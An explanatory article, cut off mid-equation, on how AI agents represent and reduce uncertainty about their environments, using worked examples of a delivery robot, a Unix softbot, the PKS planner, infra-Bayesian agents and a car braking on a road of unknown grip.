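# How AI systems represent unknown environments, and how their assumptions about the world can be extracted

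## What an agent can know, estimate or assume about its environment

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a self-driving car or a program that sorts files on request. Its environment is everything outside it that affects what it senses or what its actions bring about. Few agents outside board games start with a complete description of their environment. An agent may not know the value of a quantity, how the environment changes, or what the environment contains, but it still has to act. Researchers therefore need to work out how an agent can record and reduce its own ignorance, and how people can find out what a finished system assumes when nobody wrote most of those assumptions down.

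An invented example can introduce the vocabulary. A delivery robot enters an office building for the first time, with a parcel for a room on the fourth floor. Its route from the loading bay includes a lift, a corridor, and a fire door that someone or something keeps shutting.

### The loop and its notation

Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, uses the standard engineering picture, a closed loop:

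> environment → sensors → system → actuators → environment

He writes x_E for the variables of the environment (where the lift is, whether the fire door is open), y for the sensor readings, x_S for the variables of the system (battery charge, the map in memory) and z for the commands sent to the actuators (here, the wheels). The robot receives y rather than x_E itself, and y may be incomplete. For example, a laser scanner can miss a glass wall because light passes straight through it.

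Sequential decision theory describes the same loop in symbols. A state s is everything the model distinguishes about the environment at one moment, such as "robot in corridor, door open, lift on floor 2". An action a is something the robot can do. The dynamics are the rule by which the state changes, usually a table of probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. If P(door shut | door open, wait one minute) = 0.25, an open door has a 25% chance of being shut after the robot waits one minute. A reward R is a number that scores each step, higher for a delivery and lower for a delay. Together these form a Markov decision process (MDP), which *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) writes as the tuple (S, A, P, R) of states, actions, dynamics and rewards. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state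 and action, not on earlier ones. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

The robot cannot see the door from the loading bay, so it does not know which state it is in. This case can be modelled as a partially observable Markov decision process, a framework that *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought to AI from operations research. The robot now keeps a belief, which is a probability for every state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) splits the belief update into two steps. The prediction step applies the dynamics to the old belief to get a predicted probability for each state. The update step multiplies each predicted probability by the probability of the new observation in that state, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

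Suppose the robot gave the door a probability of 0.8 of being open a minute ago. If an open door stays open for a minute with probability 0.75 and nobody reopens a shut one, the predicted probability that the door is open now is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The camera then reports "open", which it does for 90% of open doors and 20% of shut ones. This gives 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 for open and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for shut, so the updated probability that the door is open is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.08), or about 0.87.

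All of this assumes the robot has the table P. If it doesn't, Zhu notes, the history of past steps is useful even when the robot can see the whole state, because past transitions are evidence about the transition rule.

A world model is anything from which one can predict the environment's dynamics, and it may be explicit or implicit. A robot with an explicit model might store the lift's waiting time for each hour of the day and plan with those figures. A robot with an implicit model might have learned by trial and error that taking the ramp earns more reward at nine in the morning. It stores no waiting times, but it learned to take the ramp at nine only because the lift is slow then. There are theorems about how much of a world model an outsider can recover from behaviour alone.

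### Three kinds of uncertainty

Seshia divides uncertainty about the environment into three kinds. The first is uncertainty about parameters, where the designer knows the variables and the form of the dynamics but not all of the numbers. The robot's lift needs c seconds for its doors and k seconds for each floor, so a ride over n floors takes c + kn seconds. Two rides of different lengths are enough to determine c and k, though a few more are needed if the timing is noisy.

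The second kind of unknown is the environment's dynamics. The robot has a variable for whether the fire door is open or shut, but doesn't know what makes it change, which could be a timer, draughts or people going to lunch. The third kind is variables missing from the robot's model. A night guard shuts doors as he walks through the building, but the robot's software has no variable that represents him.

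Unknown dynamics are harder than unknown parameters because there are many more numbers to estimate. The lift has only two. Ten doors, each open or shut, make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and with five actions the table of dynamics has 1,024 × 5 × 1,023 free entries, a little over five million. The robot can shrink the table by assuming that the doors move independently of one another. The problem is then close to one of unknown parameters, but the assumption may be false.

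When a variable is missing, collecting more of the same data can't remove the resulting error. A log of door positions that omits the guard gives decent averages but poor predictions. The omission also breaks the Markov property. Two moments can look the same to the robot (door open, nobody near) but differ in whether the guard is round the corner, so what happened down the hall ten minutes ago becomes relevant to predicting what happens next.

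Seshia calls the second and third kinds "much harder" than the first but does not rank one above the other. The ranking also has exceptions. Halpern and colleagues find that unknown states alone cause no major problem, because a robot that opens a door onto an unmapped room can add the room and carry on. Unknown actions are worse. The robot may be able to call the lift by radio but lack the command for it, and an agent unaware that anything is missing has no reason to explore. Their model adds an "explore" action and a probability D(j, t) that exploring finds something new when j actions remain to be found and t − 1 attempts have failed. D rises with each failure when someone is looking for the power button on a phone, because less surface remains to check, but falls when a mathematician is looking for a proof, because each failure makes it less likely that a proof exists. If D is too low,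 no algorithm ever learns to act near-optimally, even if it is told how many actions are undiscovered. A somewhat higher D allows learning in exponential time, and a still higher D allows it in polynomial time.

### Chance, ignorance and what has no variable

*It's all in your head* (2026) explains that philosophers call ignorance epistemic uncertainty and chance aleatory uncertainty. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether more data would help. Suppose two robots both estimate a one-half probability that a lift is busy. The first has tried the lift twice and found it busy once; the second has tried it 1,000 times and found it busy 500 times. If both began by treating every long-run rate as equally likely, finding the lift busy once more moves the first robot's estimate from 0.5 to 0.6 and the second's from 0.5 to 0.5005. The first robot is mostly ignorant and should gather more data,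 while the second, at least within its model, faces chance and should plan around it.

A coin toss counts as chance until someone knows the full physical state of the coin. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the distinction between chance and missing knowledge is unambiguous only within a given model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the same point more generally, noting that a richer model can find structure in what a simpler one treats as noise. For example, the fire door appears to shut at random when the robot's model leaves out the guard. If the model includes a variable for the guard, much of that randomness becomes uncertainty about where he is now.

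Researchers also disagree about how to measure ignorance. *Position* (2025), a critique of the distinction as applied to language-model agents, considers a belief split between two extreme values, 0 and 1. For the robot, this would be a belief that a service door is either always locked at night or never locked. The robot's ignorance is about as large as it can be if ignorance means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but very small if it means the size of the set of those hypotheses.

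Brooks (2007), in *Parametric POMDPs for Planning in Continuous State Spaces*, describes the dominant way to locate a mobile robot, which is to maintain a probability distribution over its possible poses (position and heading), given a known map. This distribution represents the robot's uncertainty about its pose and narrows or widens with new evidence, but every probability in it assumes that the map is correct. If builders moved a wall last week, the robot may compute a precise but wrong position.

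The assumption that the floor is flat is a purer case. A two-dimensional map cannot represent height, so the robot assigns no probability to a step down ahead and has none to revise when it makes new observations. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026) reviews older literature on this point. Fauriat discloses that a language model generated the review's prose. A model's error bars do not reflect uncertainty about what the model leaves out.

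The flat floor is an implicit assumption because the robot's behaviour depends on it but nobody wrote it down. Writing "level floors only" in the manual would make it an environment assumption, a condition under which the designers guarantee that the system works. Seshia proposes introspective environment modelling, in which an algorithm derives such conditions from the system itself.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

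One apparent remedy is for the robot to consider every building it might be in, assign each a probability, and update the probabilities as evidence arrives. This relies on a condition that *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls realizability, which holds when the true environment has at least some probability in the agent's prior, the distribution it starts with. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites a standard result that if the true environment has prior weight w, the agent's total prediction loss stays below a bound proportional to log(1/w), however long it runs.

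Part of this holds even without realizability. Bayes' rule, P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / P(e), gives the new probability of a hypothesis h after evidence e. The agent predicts by averaging its hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their prior probabilities, so it gives the evidence a probability of at least P(h) · P(e | h). If a predictor's loss is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave the evidence, the agent's loss exceeds that of h by at most log₂(1/P(h)), which is ten bits for a hypothesis with a prior of 1 in 1,024. This bound holds for every hypothesis on the list, right or wrong, so the robot will predict nearly as well as the best of them, though even the best may predict poorly. Demski and Garrabrant list other possible failures: the posterior, the distribution after updating, can oscillate forever; probabilities may not match frequencies; estimates of averages and of hidden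 quantities can be badly off; and the agent may get causal structure wrong.

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) has a toy example that fits the fire door. Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses, with equal priors: it will find the door open on 20% of visits, or on 80%. The true figure is 50%. Each open door multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by four and each shut door divides them by four, so after n₁ open and n₀ shut doors the log-odds are 2(n₁ − n₀) bits. Suppose the robot then finds the door open on 55 of 100 visits. A split at least this uneven happens more than a third of the time when the true figure is 50%. Yet the odds in favour of 80% are now 2²⁰ to 1, about a million to one, even though both hypotheses are equally far from the truth. Ten shut doors in a row would bring the odds back to even. Because the difference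 between the numbers of open and shut doors keeps returning to zero, the robot will keep swinging between near-certainty in one hypothesis and near-certainty in the other for as long as it works there.

With a true rate of 60%, the robot does settle, on 80%. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states the theorem that, for a finite list of hypotheses, the posterior concentrates on the one closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here that divergence is the hypothesis's average extra log loss per visit compared with the true rate, which is 0.15 bits for the 80% hypothesis and 0.55 bits for the other. The theorem requires a unique closest hypothesis, so it doesn't cover the fifty-fifty door, where the two hypotheses are equally close.

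With larger models, the posterior is less certain to settle on even the closest hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen ran regressions whose models assumed equal noise everywhere, although about half the data points had none. The posterior favoured increasingly complex formulas, and for samples of up to about 100 the squared error averaged roughly three times that of the best formula available. In some of the experiments, performance recovered with more data. The door model is easy to fix by letting the rate take any value between 20% and 80%. The equivalent fix for larger models is to add every mixture of the hypotheses as a further hypothesis, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical.

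An agent inside its environment is also smaller than the environment it has to model. Other agents make modelling harder still. If a second delivery robot shares the building, the first might list the strategies its rival could use at the lift and work out a best reply. The second might then widen its own list to include that reply, which changes its best strategy, possibly to one that the first robot never listed. This circularity is the core of the grain-of-truth problem. Solutions are known, but the one that Demski and Garrabrant describe, reflective oracles, requires agents with unlimited processing power.

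A nonzero prior is also not enough when the agent chooses what to observe. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) gives an example, adapted here to the building. The robot knows that the ramp gets a parcel there on time in half of all attempts. A goods lift succeeds either three times in four or one time in four, and the robot gives the higher rate a probability of only 1/T², where T is the number of deliveries ahead. It chooses by Thompson sampling: it draws one hypothesis at random according to its belief and acts as though that hypothesis were true. The chance that it ever tries the lift is on the order of 1/T. If the higher rate is the true one, the robot will almost certainly never find out, and will lose an average of one success in every four deliveries. Its predictions will look accurate throughout, because it only has to predict how the ramp performs.

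One response is to replace the single probability with a set of them. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) defines an imprecise belief as a closed convex set of distributions and scores each action by its worst expectation over the set. For the fire door, the set could include every probability from 20% to 80% that the door is open. Suppose the route through the door takes 2 minutes if it is open and 10 if it is shut, while a detour takes 7. The worst case for the door is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.4 minutes, so the robot takes the detour. If the door is actually open half the time, the route through it averages 6 minutes, and the detour takes a minute longer per trip. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof-of-concept agent of this kind and reports a better worst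 case than a Bayesian agent achieves. So far the agent handles only decisions without changing states, which excludes a robot that moves through a building. The worst case also covers only the possibilities in the set, which does not include the step in the floor.

### The robot's inventory

The first row below follows the localisation method that Brooks describes; the others belong to the invented building.

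| Item | Status | Form of representation | Way to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's position and heading | Estimated | Probability distribution over poses, given the map | Compare the scan that the map predicts with the scan that arrives |
| Layout of the walls | Known, from a survey | Grid of free and blocked cells | Look for places where scans keep contradicting the grid |
| The lift's door time c and seconds per floor k | Estimated | Two numbers with error ranges | Time rides of different lengths |
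| Rule by which the fire door changes | Assumed: the same chance at every hour | One rate between 0 and 1 | Count separately for each hour and compare |
| Flatness of the floor | Assumed, implicitly | None; the map has no height | Fit a tilt sensor, or have a person walk the route |
| The night guard | Missing | None | Look for doors that shut one after another; ask the staff |

"Known" in the second row means that the designers treat the survey as settled. If builders moved a wall last week, the entry is false but still classed as "known".

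The checks in the last column can only count against an assumption. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) observes that one can establish that a model is misspecified but can never be sure that it is well specified. If doors shut one after another along a corridor every night, the robot's assumption that doors are independent is probably wrong. A month without this pattern is much weaker evidence that the assumption is right, because the guard may be on leave. The last two rows have a check only because someone other than the robot thought of floors and guards.

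## Listing what is known: a software agent in an unfamiliar file system

A person drew up the delivery robot's inventory, but in the early 1990s researchers at the University of Washington built a program that kept a similar record itself. Their softbot (short for "software robot") took requests such as "print every file in /papers" and carried them out by sending commands to Unix, an operating system that stores files in a tree of directories. At the start, the softbot had no information about which files existed, and each check took time.

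A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Older planners made the closed-world assumption, which treats anything not listed as true as false. A softbot that began with an empty list would therefore treat /papers as empty and the job of printing its files as finished. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes XII, a planner that lets the softbot distinguish what is false from what is unknown.

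### Three truth values and a local closed world

XII stores facts in a database, each with the value true or false. Any fact missing from the database is unknown by default. After some commands, this default leaves facts unknown that the softbot has learned are false. For example, `ls -a` lists every file in a directory. If it returns paper.tex and proofs.tex for /tex, the softbot learns that those two files are there and that no others are. It can't store the absence of each other file as a separate fact, because there are infinitely many possible file names.

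XII therefore keeps a second database of local closed-world statements, or LCW for short. The statement LCW(parent.dir(f, /tex)) means that, for every file f, if f is in /tex then the first database lists it there. To answer a question such as "is notes.tex in /tex?", XII goes through three steps:

1. If the first database contains the fact, return its stored value.
2. If it does not, but an LCW statement covers the fact, return "false".
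3. Otherwise return "unknown".

Before running `ls -a`, the softbot answers "unknown" to the question about notes.tex, and afterwards it answers "false". It still answers "unknown" to the same question about /mail. Golden and colleagues point out that the softbot has run a command that gives complete information, so it is not making a closed-world assumption. If the softbot knows all the files in /tex and all the files that Smith owns, it can combine the two statements to list Smith's files in /tex without running anything.

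The saving comes from one rule: never run a command to find something out when an LCW statement already covers it. In a typical file search without LCW, the softbot ran 16 redundant `ls` commands and 6 redundant `pwd` commands, which report the current directory. With LCW it ran none. Golden and colleagues gave the softbot two sets of search and file-moving problems:

| Problem set | LCW | Plans examined | Steps executed | CPU seconds |
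|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 problems, 13 solvable | With | 420 | 55 | 109 |
| 22 problems, 13 solvable | Without | 3,707 | 724 | 966 |
| 14 problems, all solvable | With | 373 | 55 | 94 |
| 14 problems, all solvable | Without | 1,002 | 140 | 160 |

Without LCW, the softbot hit a limit of 100 seconds on eight problems in the first set and one in the second. If those runs count at the full 100 seconds, they account for 800 of the 966 seconds spent on the first set and 100 of the 160 spent on the second, so most of the time LCW saved came from a few long searches. Golden and colleagues report that the softbot with LCW gave up quickly on impossible goals, while the softbot without it kept running commands in case they revealed something useful. The benefit on easy searches is less clear. In the second set, the 13 problems that finished without LCW took about 60 seconds in total, while all 14 problems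 took 94 seconds with it.

### How a complete list becomes false

The softbot's own commands can invalidate an LCW statement, and XII keeps track of this. Compressing a file in /papers makes its length unknown, so the softbot no longer knows the lengths of all the files there, although it still knows their names. Moving a new file into /papers has the same effect until the softbot reads that file's length. Moving a file out leaves the statement valid, because the softbot still knows the lengths of the remaining files. Deleting everything in a directory gives the softbot complete knowledge of its contents, whatever it knew before.

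Other people's commands are a bigger problem. Suppose a colleague saves draft.tex in /tex a minute after the softbot runs `ls -a`. XII has no record of the change, so it keeps its LCW statement and will still report that draft.tex is not there. The rule against repeated sensing then stops the softbot from running `ls -a` again, which would reveal the mistake. If its task is to copy every file in /tex and then delete the directory, it will delete draft.tex without copying it.

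Golden and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the world changes more slowly than XII plans and acts. The softbot relaxes this assumption a little by attaching expiry times to its beliefs and looking again when a belief expires. With a short expiry time, the softbot runs some of the redundant commands again, but a longer one gives a colleague more time to save a file without the softbot noticing.

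Later researchers improved the reasoning. Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas's *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption* gives a tractable method that draws every valid conclusion from such statements and no invalid ones. *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* offers comparable guarantees for actions with predictable effects, even when the set of objects is unknown or infinite. Better inference does not help with the colleague's draft, because the statement XII reasons from is wrong.

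### Planning with answers that have not arrived

The softbot alternates between planning and acting, so it can run `ls -a` and then plan with the result. PKS (Planning with Knowledge and Sensing), a planner from the University of Toronto, works out the whole plan before the first command runs. It therefore has to represent answers that it does not yet have. Petrick and Bacchus, in *A Knowledge-Based Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information and Sensing*, do this with four tables:

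- **Kf** holds known facts, both true and false, and known values, such as size(paper.tex) = 1024.
- **Kw** holds facts whose truth the agent will know at run time. After planning an `ls` in the directory kr, PKS can enter "paper.tex is in kr" here without knowing whether it is true.
- **Kv** holds quantities whose values the agent will know at run time.
- **Kx** holds lists of alternatives of which exactly one is true.

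Kw determines where a plan may branch. PKS can include "if paper.tex is in kr, do this, otherwise do that" only if the agent will know the answer when it reaches that branch. Kv lets a plan use a value that the agent will read only while carrying out the plan. In one test problem, the agent has a locked safe and a piece of paper with the combination on it, and PKS produces the plan "read the combination, then dial it" with the number left blank.

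Petrick and Bacchus also work through a search for a file, paper.tex. The root directory contains papers and mail, papers contains kr and aips, and aips contains planning. The agent knows this tree and knows that the file is in either planning or kr. Its goal is to end up in the directory that holds the file. In the table, `cd` changes the current directory and `cd ..` moves up one level.

| Step in the plan | Kf: known facts | Kw: truth known at run time | Kx: exclusive alternatives |
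|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The tree; current directory is root | Empty | paper.tex is in planning or in kr |
| `cd papers` | Current directory is papers | Empty | Unchanged |
| `cd kr` | Current directory is kr | Empty | Unchanged |
| `ls` | Unchanged | Whether paper.tex is in kr | Unchanged |
| `cd ..` | Current directory is papers | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Branch A: it is in kr | Add: in kr, not in planning | Empty | Empty |
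| A: `cd kr` | Current directory is kr; goal reached | Empty | Empty |
| Branch B: it is not in kr | Add: not in kr, in planning | Empty | Empty |
| B: `cd aips`, `cd planning` | Current directory is planning; goal reached | Empty | Empty |

Kv stays empty because none of these commands returns a value. A command that read the file's size would add size(paper.tex) to it.

Because of the exclusive alternative, the agent learns on either branch whether the file is in planning, even though it looks only in kr. PKS treats an action differently from an observation. If the agent had instead copied paper.tex into kr, PKS would delete the alternative without concluding anything about planning, because the file might then be in both directories.

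The tables can be much smaller than a list of every way the world might be. In one test problem, an agent has to make 100 packages safe, one of which contains a bomb, by dunking them in 60 toilets, any of which may be clogged. The toilets alone allow 2⁶⁰ combinations of clogged and clear, about a billion billion, but PKS doesn't need to distinguish them. The agent has to flush a toilet to know that it is clear and dunk a package to know that it is safe, so PKS plans to flush and dunk until it has dunked every package. It found this plan in under 12 seconds. Petrick and Bacchus acknowledge that the problem is almost trivial when described this way, and that the published results of the main rival planner covered only much smaller versions.

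### What the tables cannot hold

PKS is compact because it excludes most kinds of "or" statement. Suppose there is a copy of paper.tex in planning, in kr or in both. PKS can't record that at least one of these is true, so an agent that looks in kr and finds no copy won't conclude that there must be one in planning.

PKS also loses links between unknown facts. Suppose an agent drops a box without knowing whether it is fragile. Afterwards the box is either both fragile and broken or neither, but PKS cannot represent that link. It deletes "the box is not broken" and leaves both facts unknown.

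Petrick and Bacchus (2004), in *Extending the Knowledge-Based Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information and Sensing*, recover some of these links by reasoning backwards. In their example, an agent pours an unidentified liquid on a healthy lawn and then looks at the lawn. If the grass is dead, the liquid was poisonous, and if it is alive, the liquid was not. The extended PKS draws both inferences while it is still planning. If the agent pours two liquids, a living lawn shows that neither was poisonous, but a dead one shows only that at least one was, which PKS still can't record. The method also assumes that the agent knows everything its actions do and that nothing else changes the world. If a neighbour killed the lawn with weedkiller, PKS would conclude that the liquid was poisonous even if it wasn't.

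PKS was also weak at handling numbers, because it could use a quantity in arithmetic only if the exact value was known during planning. Petrick later added ranges in *An Extension of Knowledge-Level Planning to Interval-Valued Functions*, so an entry can record that a file's size lies between two limits.

The tables don't record degrees of belief either. If paper.tex is in kr nine times out of ten, PKS records the same alternative as it would for even odds, so it has no basis for checking kr first. It also treats two different names as two different objects, so it can't represent uncertainty about whether they belong to the same file. Other representations can handle other kinds of ignorance. For example, a learner can mark which transitions are known, and a probabilistic model can leave the number of objects open.

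### A probability model that leaves some things blank

PKS can leave a fact out of all four tables. An agent with a single probability distribution can't leave such a gap, because the distribution assigns a number to every event it covers, even those the agent knows nothing about. Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical framework that allows such gaps. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed it with Alex Appel, explained it in an interview with Filan (2021). Each hypothesis is a set of distributions, like the range of probabilities for the fire door, and the agent again plans for the worst case in the set.

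Kosoy's example is an endless sequence of bits. One hypothesis is that every bit in an even position is 0, with no rule for the odd positions. For the first four bits, this allows 0000, 0010, 1000 and 1010. The corresponding set contains every probability distribution over those four strings, and the same goes for longer sequences.

Filan asked why the agent should not average over the set. An even average gives each of the four strings a probability of ¼, which treats the odd bits as independent tosses of a fair coin. Over 100 odd positions, this implies a 96% chance that between 40 and 60 of the bits are 1, although the hypothesis does not constrain them. Any other average would also give definite predictions. Kosoy adds that an agent can only work with distributions simple enough for it to compute, so a Bayesian agent is in effect certain that the whole world is that simple, whereas an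 infra-Bayesian agent can believe this of the even bits alone.

The two agents bet differently. Suppose that at each odd position the agent can bet that the bit is 0, winning 1.10 units if it is right and losing 1 unit if it is wrong. A Bayesian agent that is certain the odd bits come from a fair coin expects to gain 0.05 units per bet and always accepts. If someone sets every odd bit to 1, this agent loses 1,000 units in 1,000 bets and never changes its mind. An infra-Bayesian agent with only the even-bit hypothesis always declines, because the worst distribution in its set makes every odd bit 1. If the odd bits do come from a fair coin, this agent misses an average gain of 50 units over 1,000 bets.

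The infra-Bayesian agent can do better if it has more than one hypothesis. Kosoy describes a prior over sets, in which the agent finds the worst expected result within each set and then averages these results using its prior probabilities. Suppose the agent gives a probability of one half to "the odd bits are fair" and one half to "the odd bits can be anything". Over 1,000 bets, a policy of stopping once the agent is 30 units behind gains more than 45 units on average if the bits are fair, and loses less than 31 in the worst case. The average is a gain of at least 7 units, so the policy beats declining every bet.

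Plans like this make it harder to update beliefs. Kosoy explains that a policy chosen for its worst case may accept a poor result in one situation to avoid a worse one in another. If the agent then updates every distribution in the usual way and ignores the situations that did not arise, it may abandon its own plan halfway through. She and Appel therefore attach two numbers to each distribution: the probability, at the start, of the present situation, and the expected utility in the situations that did not happen.

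### Objections to planning for the worst case

People rarely plan for the worst case, which can be far from the average one. They don't organise the next minute around the possibility of a stroke, for example. Defenders of infra-Bayesianism reply that the agent can also have a hypothesis that puts a low upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and can learn from evidence that this hypothesis holds. The agent then assumes the worst only about what its hypotheses leave open. The betting example supports this reply, but the agent took the bets only because someone had included the fair coin in its list of hypotheses, so its behaviour depends heavily on that list.

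A more serious difficulty is that the true environment must still lie inside at least one of the sets. This is easier to satisfy than ordinary realizability, since a set needs to be right only about what it rules out. But if bit 7,000 is 1, the even-bit hypothesis is false and its guarantee no longer applies. Some sceptics also doubt that the gain is large, because a set narrow enough to guide useful action might need nearly as much detail as a full description of the world. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* gives supporters a partial answer, since it covers models that merge many detailed states into a few coarse ones. An agent using such a model makes no claim about the detailed dynamics but still has a performance guarantee in the full environment.

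The colleague's draft shows how this might work in a file system. Suppose the softbot has copied the files it listed a minute ago and is about to delete /tex. Its hypothesis is that the chance of someone having added a file since then is between 0 and 5%. Losing a file counts as a loss of 100 units, and running `ls` again counts as a loss of 1. The worst expected loss from deleting now is 0.05 × 100 = 5 units, which is more than 1, so the softbot runs `ls` again. A Bayesian softbot with a single estimate of 0.5% calculates an expected loss of only 0.5 units, so it deletes the directory without checking.

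The 5% limit is itself a claim about the environment. If another program writes to /tex every few seconds, the limit is wrong, and a softbot that relies on it can still delete files it has never seen.

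## Unknown parameters: braking on a road of unknown grip

The softbot did not know which files existed. A car coming to an unfamiliar stretch of road may know everything it needs for stopping except one number. If it brakes as hard as its tyres allow on level ground, its stopping distance is

> d = v²/(2μg)

Here v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and μ is the grip, the largest braking force the tyres can produce divided by the weight they carry. The braking distance is measured from the moment the brakes take hold. Seshia gives typical braking distances of 24 to 48 m at 20 m/s (45 mph), depending on the surface. In the formula, these distances correspond to grips of about 0.85 and 0.42.

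### A probability for each grip

Suppose the car considers three levels of grip: 0.8 for a dry road, 0.5 for a wet one and 0.2 for packed snow. Based on the weather and season, it assigns them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. It then brakes lightly and measures a small amount of wheel slip. Wheels seldom slip that much on a dry road and usually slip more on snow, so the probability of this measurement is 0.1 on a dry road, 0.6 on a wet one and 0.1 on snow.

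| Grip μ | Stopping distance from 20 m/s | Prior | Probability of the measured slip | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25.5 m | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.070 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 40.8 m | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.150 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 102 m | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.02 |

Rescaling the products to sum to 1 gives the last column. The expected stopping distance rises from 33 m before the test to about 37 m after it. Using the average grip, 0.59, in the formula would give about 35 m. This is too short because distance is proportional to 1/μ, so the slippery surfaces lengthen it by more than the dry one shortens it.

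But if a stationary lorry is 37 m ahead, the car stops in time only on a dry road, so it hits the lorry with probability 0.69. If the lorry is 45 m ahead, the probability falls to 0.02, but any collision would be at nearly 15 m/s. The car therefore needs all three probabilities and has to weigh each outcome by how bad it is.

### Planning for the worst grip

The car could instead plan for the worst of the three grips, as the delivery robot did with the fire door. It would then allow 102 m for stopping or, if it can see only 45 m ahead, slow to about 13 m/s. The brake test doesn't help this car, because it has only a set of possible grips, with no probabilities to revise. A measurement can shrink the set only by showing that a grip is impossible, and a small slip is possible on all three surfaces.

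The same choice arises in decision processes with many states. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a survey, defines an interval MDP as one that gives each transition a lower and an upper bound instead of a single probability. For hard braking, the bounds might be 0.80 to 0.98 for stopping in time, 0.01 to 0.10 for a slow collision and 0.01 to 0.05 for a fast one. To find the worst case, a planner starts every outcome at its lower bound, which leaves 0.18 of the probability to distribute. It then raises the worst outcome as far as its upper bound allows, then the next worst, until the 0.18 is used up. This gives 0.05 for a fast collision, 0.10 for a slow one and 0.85 for stopping. The calculation is quick enough to repeat for every state and action.

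A convex MDP allows any convex set of distributions, meaning a set that contains every mixture of its members. It can therefore relate probabilities to each other in ways that separate intervals cannot, for example by requiring that fast collisions are never more likely than slow ones. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) recommends convex MDPs for representing uncertainty in transition probabilities learned from data.

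Interval MDPs compute the worst case separately for each state and action, so they are a poor model of a single unknown number such as grip. If the car has just stopped in 26 m, its tyres must have a grip of about 0.8 on this road, but the interval model still allows braking as weak as on snow at the next junction.

A distribution works better when the probabilities come from good records and the losses average out over many trips, as with brake wear or arrival times. A set works better when a single failure is intolerable or nobody can defend the probabilities. But someone has to decide where the set ends, just as someone had to choose the softbot's 5% limit. Adding black ice, with a grip of 0.1, doubles the worst stopping distance to 204 m. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry warn that overly permissive environment models produce too many false alarms to be useful. Similarly, *Autonomous Emergency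 Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop* (Sullivan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that overestimating grip leads to collisions, while underestimating it makes drivers distrust the system and perhaps switch it off. Designers can compromise by limiting the chance of failure. After the brake test, a car with a 5% limit can plan for a grip of 0.5, while one with a 1% limit must still plan for snow.

### Braking in order to learn

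The brake test takes a little time and makes the ride slightly less comfortable, and its value depends on what the car does with the result. Suppose driving on at 20 m/s leads to an average loss of 100 units if the road is snowy and no loss otherwise, while slowing down leads to a loss of 4 units on any surface. Without a test, driving on has an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5 units, so the car slows down and loses 4.

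Suppose the test can show almost no slip, a little or a lot, and that on snow these results have probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.85. The car slows down only if the test shows a lot of slip. The chance that the road is snowy and the car keeps its speed is 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075, which gives an average loss of 0.75 units. If a lot of slip has a probability of 0.05 on a dry road and 0.10 on a wet one, the car slows down about 10% of the time, for an average loss of 0.41 units. The total is 1.16 units, so the test is worth doing if running it adds a loss of less than 2.84 units.

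The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum studied this problem around 1960 and called it dual control, because each action both controls the system and produces information about it. A controller that ignores the second effect may never get the information it needs. In ordinary driving, the tyres stay well below their limit, where the relation between slip and force is much the same on every surface. *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) estimates grip as the highest traction a car has reached without slipping, which is only a lower bound if the car is driven gently. A camera is of limited help because grip varies widely between wet roads. Sullivan and colleagues cite values from 0.3 to 0.9, which give stopping distances from 68 m down to 23 m at 20 m/s.

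Sullivan and colleagues designed a controller that tests the road while the driver carries on as normal. It pushes the rear wheels towards the greatest force the tyres can produce and uses the front wheels to cancel the effect, so that the car accelerates as the driver asked. A particle filter, which represents a belief by many weighted guesses (here 10,000), then updates the tyre parameters. In simulation, the controller identified them within half a second of starting a test on one surface, whereas a filter that relied on the driver's inputs never identified the maximum grip. The test uses energy and makes the car respond less well to steering, so the controller runs it only when the filter's estimate is uncertain enough, the car is stable and the tyres have force to spare. When the simulated road changed from snow to wet, the tyres had too little force to spare, and the controller could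 not identify the new surface.

### The belief as part of the state

The Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process treats learning and acting as one problem. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) refers readers to work by Martin in 1967 and Duff in 2002 for the details. The state now has two parts, the physical situation s and the belief b about the unknown parameters. Before the brake test, the car is at 20 m/s with the belief (0.70, 0.25, 0.05). After a small slip, it is at a slightly lower speed with the belief (0.31, 0.67, 0.02). *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the value of such a state as

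> V(s, b) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b, a) V(s′, b′) ]

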